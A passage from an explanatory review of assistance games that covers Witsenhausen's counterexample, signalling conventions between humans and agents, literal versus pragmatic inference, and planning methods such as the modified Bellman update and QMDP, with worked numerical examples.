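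Zhu and Başar (2026) work through the standard case in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. The starting number has mean 0 and variance 25, the noise has variance 1, and a shift of size u costs 0.04u². If controller 1 does nothing, the average cost is 0.962. If it cancels the number entirely, the average cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. Under the best linear rule, controller 1 removes a fixed fraction of the number and the average cost is 0.96, barely less than if it does nothing.

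A cruder rule does far better. Controller 1 moves every positive number to +4 and every negative number to −4, which adds less than 0.3634 to the average loss. Controller 2 then only has to tell +4 from −4, which it can nearly always do despite the noise. Its rare errors add less than 0.0108, so the total is below 0.3742.

Some of these moves look absurd only when each controller is considered in isolation. If the number starts at 1, controller 1 moves it away from the target, to 4, at a cost of 0.36, even though moving it to 0 would cost only 0.04. It does this because controller 2 expects +4 or −4. If the number were 0, controller 2 would mistake the noise for one of those values and shift the number by 4, which would cost 16.

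Witsenhausen's problem is known as a counterexample because it refuted the natural guess that what is best for a single controller is also best for a team. When one controller has all the information in a problem of this kind, linear rules are best. *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (2012) reports that researchers once believed certainty equivalence, which means treating estimates as the truth, was also best for teams. That belief fails when a team member can gain by encoding information in its decision.

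Signalling can reduce the loss more than a thousandfold. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, consider a case in which the starting number has a standard deviation of 500 and the penalty on effort is 400 times smaller. The best linear rule has a loss of about 1, while moving the number to the nearest point on a grid with a spacing of about 9.92 has a loss of 0.00089. They also prove that no rule can have a loss below 0.00032.

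The control theorist John Doyle objected that the controllers should simply talk to each other. Grover and Sahai (2010) accept part of this objection in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* If the controllers have a separate channel that is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity, linear rules are best and nobody needs to signal through the number. But real channels have limits, and Grover and Sahai report that for any fixed finite capacity there are cases in which signalling through the number beats linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

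Speech is also a limited channel, so informative actions can still be useful when the person can talk. How useful they are depends on how much there is to convey.

Assistance games are easier than Witsenhausen's problem in one respect. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that standard dynamic programming doesn't apply to that problem because controller 2 never sees what controller 1 saw. In an assistance game, the person's objective θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the search for the best pair of policies to a single-player POMDP. However, Malik and colleagues note that the POMDP's action space grows exponentially with the number of possible objectives.

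### The agent's side of the exchange

In the paperclip example, information flows only from the human to the agent because she moves first. Suppose the agent sets out her materials before she starts. If it sets out only paperclip wire, she makes two paperclips whatever θ is. The agent learns nothing and makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples, for an average reward of 51. If it lets her choose between wire for two paperclips and strips for two staples, her choice shows whether θ is above or below 0.5, and the average reward rises to 69.

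If the agent also makes it possible to produce one of each, the average can rise to 69.27, but only if the human uses that option as a signal and the agent reads it as one. A human who acts as though she were alone would almost never choose one of each, so the average would stay at 69. The value of using an action as a query therefore depends on the human's policy, and in a game her policy depends on what she expects the agent to do with the answer.

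### Conventions and mismatches

An optimal policy pair is one with the highest possible value V. Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, because if either player could raise the shared reward by changing policy alone, the pair wouldn't be optimal. The reverse doesn't hold, because two players can settle into an equilibrium that is worse than another.

The office-supplies game has such an equilibrium, in which the agent reads two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. A human who knows this should make the item she likes less whenever her preference is strong, since her two items matter much less than the agent's 90. Her thresholds become 39/88 and 49/88, which makes the agent's reading correct. Neither player gains by switching conventions alone. The averages below cover both conventions and the two cases where the human follows one and the agent follows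 the other.

| | Agent makes more of what she made | Agent makes the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| She makes what she prefers | 69.27 | 24.80 |
| She makes the opposite | 23.87 | 68.28 |

The backward convention lowers the reward by only about 1, because she wastes two items. A mismatch lowers it by over 40. The pair would do much better than under a mismatch, with a reward of 51.5, if the agent ignored her and always made 50 of each.

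The optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and agent can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Computing it assumes that somebody can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. They left the coordination problem to future work.

In the office-supplies game, the sensible convention earns slightly more than the backward one, but when signals are free, several conventions can be equally good. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of such cases. In his account, as Fukushima and Puphal (2026) summarize it in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives.

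Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a small game of this kind. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. The pair earns 10 if he is right, loses 10 if he is wrong, and earns 0.5 if he declines to guess. Alice can signal with a lamp for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. The pair would earn 10 if they shared either convention, "on means cat" or "on means dog", but they can't agree on one beforehand. If the probability that Bob shares Alice's convention is p and he always guesses, using the lamp earns 20p − 10 on average. Removing the wall earns 5 after the payment, so she should use the lamp only when p is above 0.75. With no reason to expect either convention, p is 0.5 and removing the wall is better.

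Many of the models used the lamp anyway. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that the choice was arbitrary and then settled on "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought "on means dog" was the natural reading. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the 5 guaranteed by removing the wall, though two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. Stronger models don't reliably do better. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. The models consistently took the safe 5 when Hayler and colleagues gave them a shared text of general coordination principles.

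These were pairs of AI systems, and a person and her assistant have more in common. Fukushima and Puphal's evidence from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints, shows how much people can convey by convention. They calculated how often each played card should have failed if players had used only the literal content of the hints. Human players failed 26 percentage points less often than that. For an AI agent trained to read hints literally, the gap was under 2 points. Part of the human gap may come from partners choosing to hint at playable cards. The players also came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, whereas most people have no such manual for their assistants.

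A richer code can also do more harm if the agent misreads it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied an agent that helps someone choose repeatedly among options when she doesn't yet know which is best. The pair can learn as fast as possible if she treats her choices purely as messages, but the agent can do arbitrarily badly if it decodes them differently from the way she encodes them.

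Partners who meet many times can build a convention. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed a pair of learning methods for this setting, in which the human rarely changes her policy and the assistant keeps adapting to her current one. Their assistant observes the reward after every round, so it can find out when it has misread her. In the original game, the assistant never observes its reward, so a misreading can go unnoticed until she acts to correct it.

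## What must human and agent assume about each other's thinking?

An agent can't tell what a person's action means without assuming something about why she chose it. This takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others in order to explain and predict what they do. The household robot in *MindHelper* (2026) uses it simply, acting only when someone is searching for an object she can't continue her task without. The robot then infers what she is looking for and works out where it really is.

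The person has a theory of mind too. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out in *Communication in Action* that someone being watched can change her actions to influence what the observer concludes. The agent therefore has to decide how much of this reasoning to expect from the person.

### Four levels of reasoning

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac describe four players, each of whom reasons about the one before. At every step the human (H) acts first and the robot, or agent (R), responds.

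H0 is a literal human, who acts as though she were alone. Her choices follow the Boltzmann model:

P₀(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ · Q₀(s, a, θ))

Q₀ is the reward she could expect if she took action a and then finished the job by herself.

R1 is a literal agent, which assumes that the human is H0. It updates its belief b to match:

b₁(θ | a) ∝ b(θ) · P₀(a | s, θ)

R1 then scores each possible response a′ by averaging Q(s, a, a′, θ) over b₁, where Q is the reward the pair could expect if both knew θ from the next step onwards. R1 usually, but not always, picks the response with the highest score, and βᴿ sets how consistently it does so.

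H2 is a pedagogic human, who predicts how R1 would respond to each of her actions:

Q₂(s, b, a, θ) = Σ P(R1 responds with a′) · Q(s, a, a′, θ)

P₂(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ · Q₂(s, b, a, θ))

An action can be valuable to her because it moves the job forward or because it prompts R1 to help in the right way.

R3 is a pragmatic agent, which assumes that the human is H2:

b₃(θ | a) ∝ b(θ) · P₂(a | s, b, θ)

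It then chooses the response with the highest expected reward. Of the four, a designer would build only R3, which simulates the other three. R1 and R3 both use Bayes' rule, so they differ only in what they assume about the human.

The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. Bohn and Frank's *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* describes what listeners assume when they infer more than a speaker literally says. They assume that the speaker is cooperative and rational, and that she chose the most informative of the things she could have said. In principle, the same analysis applies to actions without words.

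### Two shapes made of blocks

Lazarski and Fisac illustrate the four levels with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Both shapes contain a stack of two. The low shape has two more blocks beside the stack, while the L has one more on top and one beside it. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

The person places the first block. The robot learns nothing from this, since she doesn't mind where the shape stands or which way it faces. The robot puts the second block on top. Each now has one block left, and she goes first.

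| Her block, then the robot's | Reward if she wants the low shape | Reward if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose she is a perfectly rational H0. If she wants the low shape, she always puts her block at the side. If she wants the L, both places are equally good, so she chooses each half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the low shape. After a block at the side, R1's belief in the low shape is

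b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is 0.4 / 1.2, or one third. R1 then expects 0.67 from putting its block at the side and 1.33 from putting it on top, so it puts the block on top and completes the L. If she had started with the top instead, R1 would have been certain that she wanted the L and would have completed it with a block at the side, so she gets the L either way.

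The same happens at any prior below one third. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational human, so she can't overcome the limit by choosing more carefully. Lazarski (2026) also stresses this in *One Step to Alignment*. More generally, suppose her true goal has k equally good first actions, and all of them are among the m equally good first actions for a rival goal. R1's belief in the true goal can then rise no higher than mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If k = m, it doesn't rise at all.

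A real person could protest by putting her block somewhere absurd. Lazarski and Fisac leave out such moves because they are very unlikely under either goal, and suggest that a robot would typically stop if it saw one.

### How the pragmatic agent reaches certainty

H2 imagines how R1 would respond. With b = 0.2 and βᴿ = 1, R1 follows a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time. It follows a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. Her options are therefore worth:

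| Her block | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| side | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 |
| top | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

H0 had no preference between the two places when she wanted the L, but H2 prefers the top. A perfectly rational H2 puts her block at the side only if she wants the low shape. When R3 sees a block at the side, its belief in the low shape goes to 1, it adds the second side block, and the pair earns 2. This works from any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

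The result depends on H2 expecting R1 to make occasional mistakes. A flawless R1 with a prior of 0.2 would complete the L whatever H2 did, so both of her options would be worth the same and neither could be a signal. If βᴿ is 5 instead of 1, her preference for the top when she wants the L shrinks from 0.44 to 0.07.

She also has to be very consistent. If R3 assumes βᴴ = 10 and keeps the values in the table, a block at the side makes it 95% sure of the low shape. At βᴴ = 5 it is 71% sure, and below about 2.7 it builds the L, just as R1 does. R3's certainty therefore depends on an ideal human who acts reliably on small differences. Lazarski and Fisac checked their method by calculation on this one example and didn't test whether people reason this way.

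### When one round of reasoning is enough

In principle, an H4 could anticipate R3, an R5 could interpret H4, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in some games nothing is gained by going past R3. These games meet two conditions:

- Every goal has at least one action that is best for H2, and no action is best for two goals.
- Each of these signals is free, meaning that the pair can still earn as much afterwards as if the agent had known the goal all along.

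Their theorem states that in such a game, as both players approach perfect rationality, H2 and R3 form an optimal equilibrium. In the proof, H2's action identifies the goal, so R3 responds as it would if it had been given the goal at the start. Since signaling the goal does not reduce the reward, the pair gets as much reward as a fully informed pair could.

The office-supplies game from the previous section fails both conditions. The human has only three possible actions, so she can't give a separate signal for every θ between 0 and 1, and signalling with one of each slightly reduced her reward from her own items. Separate signals also require the human to have at least as many distinct actions as there are goals. That rules out any one-step solution to Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, which has far more goals than actions.

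The algorithm checks these conditions. For each human action, it calculates R1's belief and likely response, then the action's value to H2 under each goal. It then lists the best actions for every goal. If an action appears on two lists, or would reduce the reward the pair can achieve, the algorithm reports that the game doesn't qualify. Otherwise it returns the lists as a codebook, which R3 uses to look up the goal. The computation grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and agent actions, whereas planning over beliefs quickly becomes intractable.

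If the game fails the check, though, the algorithm provides no policy. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work the case where an action narrows down the possible goals without identifying one. An agent would have reason to query through its actions in that case, but not in games that pass the check, where the human's first move already reveals the goal.

### Reasoning without a lowest level

An earlier solution has no H0 at the bottom. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac and colleagues look for a policy and an interpretation that fit each other. At each turn the agent acts first. The human sees its action r and then chooses a:

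P(a | s, b, r, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a, r, θ))

The agent interprets her choice by the same formula:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a | s, b, r, θ)

Q and b′ depend on each other, because Q includes future reward, which depends on the agent's next belief, b′, and b′ depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last turn and find, at each turn, a policy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other, called a fixed point. This replaces the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, but the human must know what the agent currently believes or infer it from the agent's actions.

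In the cooking example, the recipe is either soup or salad. Both need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. The person wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot doesn't learn what she wants from this. From the same wait, a pragmatic robot infers that she must want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to confirm its guess.

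With four recipes, the simulated pairs cooked the right one this often:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acts as a lone expert, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The gain is large except when the human chooses almost at random. But in both rows the simulated human behaves exactly as the robot assumes, so the figures don't measure how well the robot does when that assumption is wrong.

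There may also be several fixed points, for the same reason that a game may have several conventions. Lazarski and Fisac's method chooses one by starting from H0. A block at the side comes to mean the low shape because someone working alone would be more likely to put it there if she wanted that shape.

### Do people teach by acting?

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people act differently when they want an observer to learn. They recruited 60 people online and gave them a grid with three possible goals. Half had to reach the right one. The others had to show a partner where it was, and earned a bonus if the partner did well. For two of the goals, one path made it clearer than the others which goal the person was heading for. People showing a partner the goal took that path 1.8 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had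 to reach it.

In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People who were just doing the task took short routes. Those who were demonstrating it to teach went out of their way to visit several safe colours and often looped back over tiles they had already crossed, but they still won about as many points as the others.

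Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the reward function better from the showing paths. People can therefore help an agent by teaching it even if it doesn't expect to be taught. The remaining question is whether the agent should expect teaching.

### The danger of reading too much into an action

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, compare two mistakes: a literal agent can meet a pedagogic human, or a pragmatic agent can meet a literal one. They number the levels differently and call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic". In the notation used above, they prove that

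V(H2, R3) ≥ V(H2, R1) ≥ V(H0, R1) ≥ V(H0, R3)

where V is the expected reward of the pair. R3 is the best response to H2, which gives the first inequality. H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does, which gives the second. R1 is the best response to H0, which gives the third. This holds in any game with a shared reward, and the human needn't be optimal as long as teaching doesn't make her do worse with R1. Treating a teacher as a literal human can therefore never be worse than the opposite mistake.

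In one of their examples, a robot is trying to learn whether people may walk on the grass, and it sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that the person would take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed, so, starting from even odds, it becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching and would always walk on the grass to show that it was allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If the person wasn't trying to teach anything, the literal robot's conclusion is reasonable and the pragmatic robot's is far too strong.

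The block game gives the same ranking. These are the rewards with perfectly rational players and a prior of 0.2 for the low shape:

| Human and agent | She wants the low shape | She wants the L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic human, literal agent | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, literal agent | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, pragmatic agent | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

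The pragmatic agent loses in the last row because a literal human who wants the L puts her block at the side half the time, and the agent takes this as a request for the low shape. At this prior, the pragmatic agent does better on average than the literal agent only if more than half of people are pedagogic. At a prior of 0.05, the share has to be above 89%. When the prior is above one third, the two agents respond in the same way.

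### What happened with real people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. A literal and a pragmatic robot each guessed which of the eight reward functions the person had. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one when people were teaching, though not significantly. With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot was more accurate.

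Part of the explanation is that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the model describes. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

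A better model of people may not solve this problem. A blend of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either did alone, but the pragmatic robot was no more accurate when it used the blend. Milli and Dragan point out that a model that predicts actions better can still be worse for inferring goals.

Their proof uses nine observations of two types of people. The first type chose action 1 twice and action 2 once, while the second type chose action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model correctly predicts that the second type chooses action 2 a third of the time, and the other predicts two thirds. The correct model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the wrong model does. But if an agent starts from even odds between the types, it learns nothing from action 2 using the correct model, whereas the wrong model makes it two-thirds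 sure that the person is of the second type. Two of the three people who chose action 2 were of that type, so the wrong model is better at identifying people. In this example, its error happens to offset the agent's false assumption that the two types are equally common, when the second is twice as common.

These results are a good reason to be wary of a pragmatic agent that has never interacted with its user, but they come from one task and one model of teaching. The participants also thought they were teaching another person and got no feedback, so they couldn't see how a robot interpreted their teaching and adjust.

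### Control or average performance?

In a direct reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic agent responds more to what the human does than a literal agent does, even when its model of her is inaccurate. This gives her more control over the outcome and guards against the overconfidence of literal agents.

The block game supports the point about control. With a prior of 0.2, someone who wants the low shape can't get it from a literal agent. A pragmatic agent builds it for her even if she is a literal human who isn't trying to signal anything. If we judge each agent by the goal it serves worst, the pragmatic agent earns at least 1 on average and the literal agent earns 0. This matters most if the prior is wrong about a particular user, because she may have the goal that the literal agent ignores.

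The reply doesn't answer the objection about average performance. If the prior is right and people are literal, the pragmatic agent still earns 1.2 and the literal agent 1.6. The pragmatic agent can also be overconfident. When a literal human who wants the L puts her block at the side, the agent becomes certain that she wants the low shape, and no block is left to correct it. She could have prevented this by putting her block on top, but only if she had known what that would mean to the agent, so a pragmatic agent gives the most control to people who know how it will interpret them.

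A literal agent is safer with strangers when its prior is reliable and a misreading is hard to undo. The case for a pragmatic agent is stronger when the same person uses it repeatedly, when its prior may give her goal far too little probability, or when she can easily correct the agent.

### Reading words and actions together

The person in the block game could say which shape she wants, but people often say only part of what they mean and expect the listener to infer the rest from their own actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". She presumably wants three of each.

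Their assistant, CLIPS, avoids most of the nested reasoning. It assumes that the human makes a joint plan for both of them, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the planned actions aloud. It expects her to count on the assistant's cooperation, without working through what the assistant thinks about her. The assistant weighs each combination of goal g and plan π by

P(g, π) × P(her words | π) × P(her actions | π)

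A language model estimates how likely someone with a given plan would be to use those words. The rest of the calculation is ordinary Bayesian inference.

The assistant leaves its own actions out of the product because they come from its own policy and aren't evidence of her goal. If it included them, it could treat having stood still as evidence that she wanted something she didn't need help with.

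Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles, in which players use coloured keys to open doors and reach gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks. The table shows the average probability that the assistant gave to the true goal:

| Evidence used | Keys and gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

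Using both also saved time, since the alternatives needed plans 26% to 68% longer. On the puzzles, 100 human judges gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their judgments about how to help closely matched those of CLIPS. The average for GPT-4V, a multimodal model, was only 0.29, but it has long been superseded, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

Words and actions also fail in different circumstances. In the teaching game in *Show or Tell* (2020), teacher and learner sometimes perceived things differently. This harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were worse at conveying nuance. An agent that can use both language and demonstrations has some protection against either problem.

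CLIPS still only interprets what the human says and does. Like Fern and colleagues' helper, it does not account for the value of information when choosing actions, but it can act sensibly when uncertain. In one puzzle, the human asks it to unlock a red door when there are two, and it chooses the one that leads to both gems she may want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over beliefs as the next step, so that the assistant could choose actions, and eventually questions, for what they would reveal.

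### Learning how the agent reads you

A person who controls an agent through signals has to learn how the agent interprets them. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, studied this with a robot arm that a person steers by joystick while the robot guesses what she is reaching for and helps. If a notepad and a marker lie close together, pointing straight at the notepad is ambiguous. Pointing well to the side of the notepad, away from the marker, is much clearer, but a new user has no reason to think of that.

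Their robot teaches her by moving the arm. It first works out her likeliest task θ*. Then it chooses the movement that would have been the clearest signal for that task if she had made it herself, as long as the movement still helps:

maximise b′(θ*) subject to V(s, θ*) − Q(s, a, θ*) ≤ ε

Here b′(θ*) is the probability the robot would assign to the task after seeing that movement as her input, and V − Q is the reward the robot gives up by exaggerating. With ε = 0 the robot only helps, and as ε grows it demonstrates more and helps less. If she occasionally tries every joystick direction and copies what the robot shows her, the expected number of misunderstood inputs eventually stops growing. If she learned by trial and error alone, that number would keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts.

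Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with 27 people in three groups. One group had to learn the robot's convention by trial and error, another received written instructions, and the third had a robot that demonstrated the convention. In the first task, the user steered the arm to a soup can or a notepad in three different layouts. An attempt counted as a success if it reached the right object with fewer joystick inputs than average. The demonstrating robot produced significantly more successes than trial and error in all three layouts, and more than written instructions in two. Demonstration was also the best of the three methods for a deliberately odd convention, in which small left-and-right movements meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "fetch the soup can".

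What people learned didn't carry over to a new layout. In all three groups, the robot's confidence in the user's true goal rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points after training. The robot wasn't helping during this test, so users may have seen no point in exaggerating. In the group with the demonstrating robot, eight of the nine people caught on within one or two attempts. The ninth took the robot's exaggerated movements for mistakes and pushed the joystick the opposite way to cancel them out.

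## Can the best mix of acting and asking be computed?

The kitchen, office-supplies and block examples are small enough to solve by hand. Most real tasks have more objectives, more actions and many more steps, so no planner could evaluate every pair of policies. Whether an agent can plan actions that also serve as queries therefore depends partly on how much of this search it can avoid.

### One planner for two players

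Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator that instructs both players, an idea from work on teams by Nayyar and colleagues (2013). The coordinator sees the state of the world and all past actions, but not θ. At each step it tells the agent what to do and gives the human a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. She then takes the action listed for her own θ.

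The coordinator's choice of rule determines both how the person acts and what her action reveals about what she wants. In the sandwich-or-soup kitchen, the rule might be "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". If she then takes bread, the coordinator knows that she wants a sandwich, but her taking bread would reveal nothing if the rule were "bread whichever you want".

The coordinator is a single decision-maker that can't see θ, so its problem is a POMDP. For every pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward, so its best policy gives the best pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the agent needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ.

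The difficulty is the number of rules. In the kitchen, the human has four actions (three ingredients or nothing) and there are two dishes, which makes 4² = 16 rules. The agent also has four actions, so the coordinator has 64 choices at each step. With 5 human actions and 10 objectives, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules before counting the agent's actions, and each further objective multiplies that number by five.

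### Predicting her reply

Malik and colleagues found that a planner doesn't have to search through these rules, because the human knows θ and sees the state. If she also knows how the agent will respond to each of her actions, she can calculate her best action. The planner can do the same calculation for each θ.

Let σ be a complete plan for the agent, consisting of its next action aᴿ and its later response to anything the human might do. If s stands for the state of the world together with θ, the value to her of an action aᴴ is

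Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α(s′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and α(s′) is the reward that the rest of the plan will earn from s′ if she has just done aᴴ. The value of the whole plan is then

α(s) = R(s) + γ · (the largest Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ) over her actions)

This is Malik and colleagues' modified Bellman update. The planner starts from the last step, where nothing remains to be done, and works backwards.

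Suppose the person and the agent each have two moves, and the agent follows the meat-first plan described earlier. After preparing meat, it copies her if she prepared bread or tomatoes and otherwise does nothing. If she wants soup, starting with tomatoes is worth 1, because the agent adds more tomatoes and she finishes with bread. Starting with bread is worth 0, because the agent adds a second slice and the soup takes only one, and starting with meat is worth 0 because there is already enough. If she wants a sandwich, starting with bread is worth 1 and starting with either of the others is worth 0. These six values show that she will choose tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich. With 5 actions and 10 objectives, the planner would need 50 such values for each plan and state of the world, whereas the coordinator had to consider nearly ten million rules.

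Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. The update divides the time and memory needed for each planning step by the number of rules.

It also makes room for human mistakes. The coordinator's solution is optimal only if the human always makes the best choice. In the modified update, the planner predicts her choice, so it can just as well predict an imperfect one. The largest Qᴴ is replaced by an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each:

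α(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ π(aᴴ | Qᴴ) · Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ)

Any model works if her choice probabilities depend only on these values, as they do in the Boltzmann model. With β = 3, she would start the soup with tomatoes 91% of the time when choosing among the three ingredients. If she made no other mistakes, the plan above would be worth 0.91 to her instead of 1.

### What the faster update could solve

Malik and colleagues tested the update in 2018 on versions of the cooking task. With two ingredients, they compared exact planning with and without it:

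| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard method. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

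For larger problems, they added the update to POMCP, a planner that estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, 30,000 simulations gave an average value of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP. They also tried a task in which a scientist and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover around a 5 × 5 grid to collect rocks, and only the scientist knows which types are valuable. Ordinary POMCP ran out of memory when the rover could take more than one step per turn. The modified version solved the task within two hours when each player could take two steps per turn.

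These gains were large, but the problems were very small. The update still has to handle every θ separately, which is impossible in a game like Minecraft, so Laidlaw and colleagues used learned search for their Minecraft task.

Even with a fast planner, the human may not behave as planned. In Malik and colleagues' simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the human and robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human chose her actions to teach the robot, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she wasn't. A pilot study with 12 people gave some encouraging signs that real people teach too, but the researchers call it very preliminary, and they had told the participants which robot was designed for a human who teaches.

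### Pretending that the doubt will vanish

A cheaper method avoids planning over beliefs altogether. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced an approximation called QMDP, which scores each action as if the agent will know everything from the next step onwards. When θ is the only hidden quantity, the score is

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) · Q(s, a, θ)

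where Q(s, a, θ) is the reward for taking action a now and then acting perfectly with θ known. The planner solves one fully visible problem for each θ and averages the answers, so it never has to work out how its belief might change.

This shortcut removes any reason to seek information. An agent that expects to learn θ for free at the next step has no use for an action that would reveal it at a cost. The earlier kitchen example, in which the agent was 60% sure that the person wanted dish A, shows the result:

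| What the agent does | QMDP score | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks A at once | 6 | 6 |
| Does hidden common preparation, then guesses | 10 | 6 |
| Asks aloud | 8 | 8 |
| Lays out both sets of ingredients | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Hidden preparation scores 10 because it has no penalty and the agent expects to know the right dish afterwards. Laying out the ingredients scores 9.5 because it has a penalty of 0.5 and seems to bring no benefit. The agent therefore chooses hidden preparation, learns nothing, and gets an average reward of 6 instead of 8.5.

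None of these scores is too low, because QMDP always gives an upper bound on the true value, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes. Each score exceeds the true value by the reward that the agent will lose because it still doesn't know θ after the action, which is 4 for hidden preparation, 1 for laying out the ingredients and 0 for a question that she always answers correctly. So QMDP most overestimates the actions that leave the agent uncertain about θ.

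If there were always something left to chop, the agent might never start on a dish. With a discount factor γ, one more step of free preparation scores 10γ, which is better than cooking A at once whenever γ is above 0.6, so the agent would choose to keep preparing at every step.

A QMDP agent can still learn, since it updates its belief after each observation, but *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) points out that any reduction in its uncertainty is incidental. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) finds that hindsight optimization, another approximation that relies on solving fully visible problems, also gives the agent no incentive to gain information.

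Incidental learning is often enough. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, say that QMDP can't produce information-seeking behaviour but can work surprisingly well in many cases. Fern and colleagues' kitchen helper, which relied on the same assumption, is one example.

QMDP is exact when its assumption is true. If the person were certain to mention the dish while the agent was chopping, hidden preparation really would be worth 10. The approximation is also exact on the agent's last move, because there are no later decisions for information to improve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a two-player version, in which both players act as if the agent will know the goal after the current step. This version is exact in the games that the one-round method accepts, because the human's first action in those games removes all doubt about the goal.

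### When the search stops too early

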